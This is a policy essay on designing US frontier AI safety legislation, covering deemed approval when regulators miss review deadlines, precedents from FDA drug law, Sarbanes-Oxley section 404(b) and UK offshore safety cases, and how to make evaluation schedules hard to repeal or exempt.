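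*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. Allowing increases makes sense because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models. But developers also learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could lower the thresholds in response. Basing coverage on capability could also fail if the tester lacks the time or access to find out what a system can do.

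> Every three months the regulator publishes the name of each developer that has extra time, along with the system covered, the reason, the end date and any missed milestone.

Railroad regulators published figures like these for each company. Publication works by embarrassing companies, so it fails if most of the industry is on the list.

### When the reviewer is late

Sometimes the developer files on time and the regulator or auditor is late. The law then has to say whether the system may be deployed in the meantime, and American drug law has tried both answers. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, a rule known as deemed approval. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which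 restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have had to wait for approval ever since. Long waits became a serious complaint. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and the FDA has worked to target dates, but a company still can't sell a drug without approval if the FDA misses its date.

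Suppose a regulator can evaluate 12 AI systems a year and developers submit 20. With deemed approval, eight systems a year reach the public unevaluated, and the public bears the risk. If nobody may release a system until the regulator accepts it, the queue grows by eight a year. After two years it holds 16 systems, and a developer that files at that point waits about 16 months. The delay harms developers and their customers, and it harms companies with only one product most.

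The choice between deemed approval and a ban until acceptance also affects behavior before anyone files. Under deemed approval, a developer benefits when the regulator is short of staff, so it has little reason to support a larger budget for the regulator and may gain by submitting thousands of pages in the busiest month. Under a ban until acceptance, developers want the regulator to have more staff, but they also have more reason to want the law repealed, and the regulator faces few consequences for being slow.

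Britain's offshore rules let a platform that had submitted a safety case operate for up to two years without the Health and Safety Executive's acceptance. An AI law could do something similar with a shorter time limit.

> If the reviewer has not decided within 90 days of a complete filing, the developer may release the system to 10,000 approved users for another 90 days. After that it must wait for the decision. The regulator returns the developer's fee and publishes the reason for the delay.

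The public bears a small part of the risk for three months, and then the developer bears the cost of waiting. The clause could fail if the regulator began calling filings incomplete to stop the clock, as Kelsey did for good reasons, so the law should also limit how often the regulator may do that.

### OpenAI's proposal for a missed deadline

The clearest recent example of deemed approval for AI is in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), which proposes a framework for Congress. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty."

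The evaluation duty would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the proposal allows another deferral whenever CAISI falls behind. Neither deferral has an end date. If Congress never funded CAISI properly, no model would ever need an evaluation, even though nobody had voted for an exemption.

OpenAI proposes this partly because developers release models in frequent small updates, and a slow agency could delay useful ones through no fault of the developer. OpenAI also wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper". Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model even if it finished on time, so the deadline could reduce the information CAISI provides but would not remove any power to stop a release. Developers would still have to hire independent auditors every year and publish CAISI's findings along with their response.

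Khan replies that the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the fewest people to spare, and that a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission" gets precaution backwards. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension, or funding that grows with the workload. This criticism of the design seems right to me, though an extension that CAISI could renew indefinitely would only shift the problem to developers.

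Governments miss deadlines often enough to matter for requirements that depend on government action. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that three tasks in President Trump's December order on state AI laws, due on March 11, 2026, were still unfinished or unannounced more than a month later. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem. Its yearly compliance audit starts one year after enactment, and any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer may do it. But a second, deeper assessment of the largest developers requires a government-licensed organization, so delays in licensing could delay that assessment.

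Other proposals could instead delay a model's release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make release conditional on testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which a company could challenge in court. The blocked model would presumably stay off the market during the court case.

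Under a draft that Anthropic circulated in October, the government would have to win in court before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The government would also have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The model would probably stay in use during the case. A quick appeal in court would protect companies from an arbitrary official, a real concern after the restrictions of June 2026, just as well as the draft does. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail testing.

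### Testing the safeguards on section 404(b)

The table compares the SEC's six postponements for small companies with the 18-month limit in the first sample clause, with total delay measured from the first deadline, April 15, 2005.

| SEC decision | Total delay | Allowed under the limit? | Other safeguard that would have removed the SEC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | 3 months | Yes | None |
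| March 2005 | 15 months | Yes | None |
| September 2005 | 27 months | No | None |
| December 2006 | 44 months | No | None |
| June 2008 | 56 months | No | Interim duties, if some small companies had already had trial audits |
| October 2009 | 62 months | No | Milestones, because companies would have prepared |

The limit would have prevented four of the six postponements. The requirement would then have applied to financial years ending on or after October 15, 2006, three months after the guidance for small companies came out and before the cheaper auditing standard existed. Thousands of companies would have faced the most expensive version of the audit, and Congress might well have exempted them sooner than it did.

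Milestones and trial audits would have prevented only the last two postponements, but they might have done more good. Attestation would have started with years ending on or after December 15, 2008, under the cheaper standard and with some evidence of its cost. Because this was during a financial crisis, small companies would have had a strong new argument for delay, which a separate panel might have either resisted or found convincing.

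The other safeguards would have had less effect on the dates. There were too many companies to grant relief by name, and a public count would have listed every small company. Coverage rules matter more for the later expansions of the exemption. The SEC could widen it because Congress had tied it to the SEC's own filing categories. Georgiev invokes the major questions doctrine against the latest expansion. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress for an agency's most consequential decisions. A dollar figure in the statute would have made that argument unnecessary.

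### What makes repeal expensive

A legislature cannot stop its successors from repealing any of these clauses, but it can attach the requirement to something that developers want to keep. In the United States, that is protection from state laws, which most current federal proposals would override.

> State laws on catastrophic risk from AI are suspended only while independent reviews under this act are taking place.

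If Congress postponed the reviews, the Illinois audit would come back into force. Khan warns that Congress might switch off state laws years before the federal system works, and the clause would also close that gap. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, is a partial precedent. Its override of state laws on AI development would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress could still drop the reviews and keep the override, but it would have to do so openly, and in 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected an override without federal rules.

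Firms that have already complied can also make repeal harder. A developer that has paid for a review and passed it loses an advantage if its competitors never need one, so it helps to review one or two developers early. Large companies did not defend section 404(b) in this way, probably because small companies were rarely their rivals. Purchasing rules may help a little. OpenAI itself proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have had no recognized safety evaluation, and private buyers or insurers could ask for one too. But a government can quickly withdraw its own purchasing terms, as the Pentagon did when it suspended outside assessments.

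### Objections to a fixed schedule

Safeguards that make a schedule hard to move could also preserve a bad test, which is a serious worry for AI because a good test can be out of date within a year. The rules should therefore fix the dates, the safety claim and the reviewer's powers, but let the regulator revise the methods. The FRONTIER Act usefully requires the government to revoke an evaluator's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. By contrast, Anthropic's draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, which Hashim criticizes because only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

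A regulator that can revise its methods can also weaken them, as Europe did when it let diesel cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The law could require public comment on every revision and forbid any that lowers the confidence a reviewer must reach. People will still disagree about whether a new test is easier than the old one.

Khan calls the audit and evaluation duties a tollbooth for startups at the moment they try to enter the frontier tier. A company exactly at the FRONTIER Act's lower thresholds has about $17 million in annual revenue and spends about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would take 6 percent of its revenue but only 0.3 percent of its spending. A company that can raise that much money is small only by revenue. Public money for a first audit would still be a reasonable concession, since it would cover the company's cost and the audit would take place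 anyway.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that a firm deadline pushes the regulator to accept weak cases. HSE may have done so as its final date approached. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse will be reluctant to refuse a product that millions of people use. The reviewer could instead allow a limited release, or accept the case with a binding list of repairs, as HSE did. The regulator could also ask outsiders to review a random sample of accepted cases each year and publish what they find. That would catch weak decisions only after the fact, but officials who expect the review may take more care.

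### When an exemption is deserved

Some requirements turn out not to be worth their cost for some firms, and a law that can never exempt those firms will lose support. The evidence for an exemption should come from firms that have met the requirement in its current form. It should show what compliance cost them, what the reviewers found, and whether another check would have found the same problems.

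Who bears the loss from an unnoticed problem also matters. An investor can read that a tiny company has no attestation and pay less for its shares. People harmed by an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk, so exempting a developer requires stronger evidence than exempting a small listed company.

A clean record will rarely provide that evidence, because there are so few developers. If auditors examined 20 safety cases and found no serious gap, the true rate of serious gaps could still be as high as 14 percent (at that rate, 20 clean results would happen about one time in 20). After five clean audits, it could be as high as 45 percent. A regulator of five developers therefore cannot rely on averages the way shareholders of thousands of small companies can.

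It is better to base an exemption on what the system can do. Suppose a developer's only covered system is two years old, and an outside tester with full access finds it less capable in every dangerous area than models anyone can download. Reviewing its safety case would prevent very little harm. The exemption should cover only that system and end when the developer substantially updates it. The tester's report should be public so that other developers can see how far their own systems are from qualifying.
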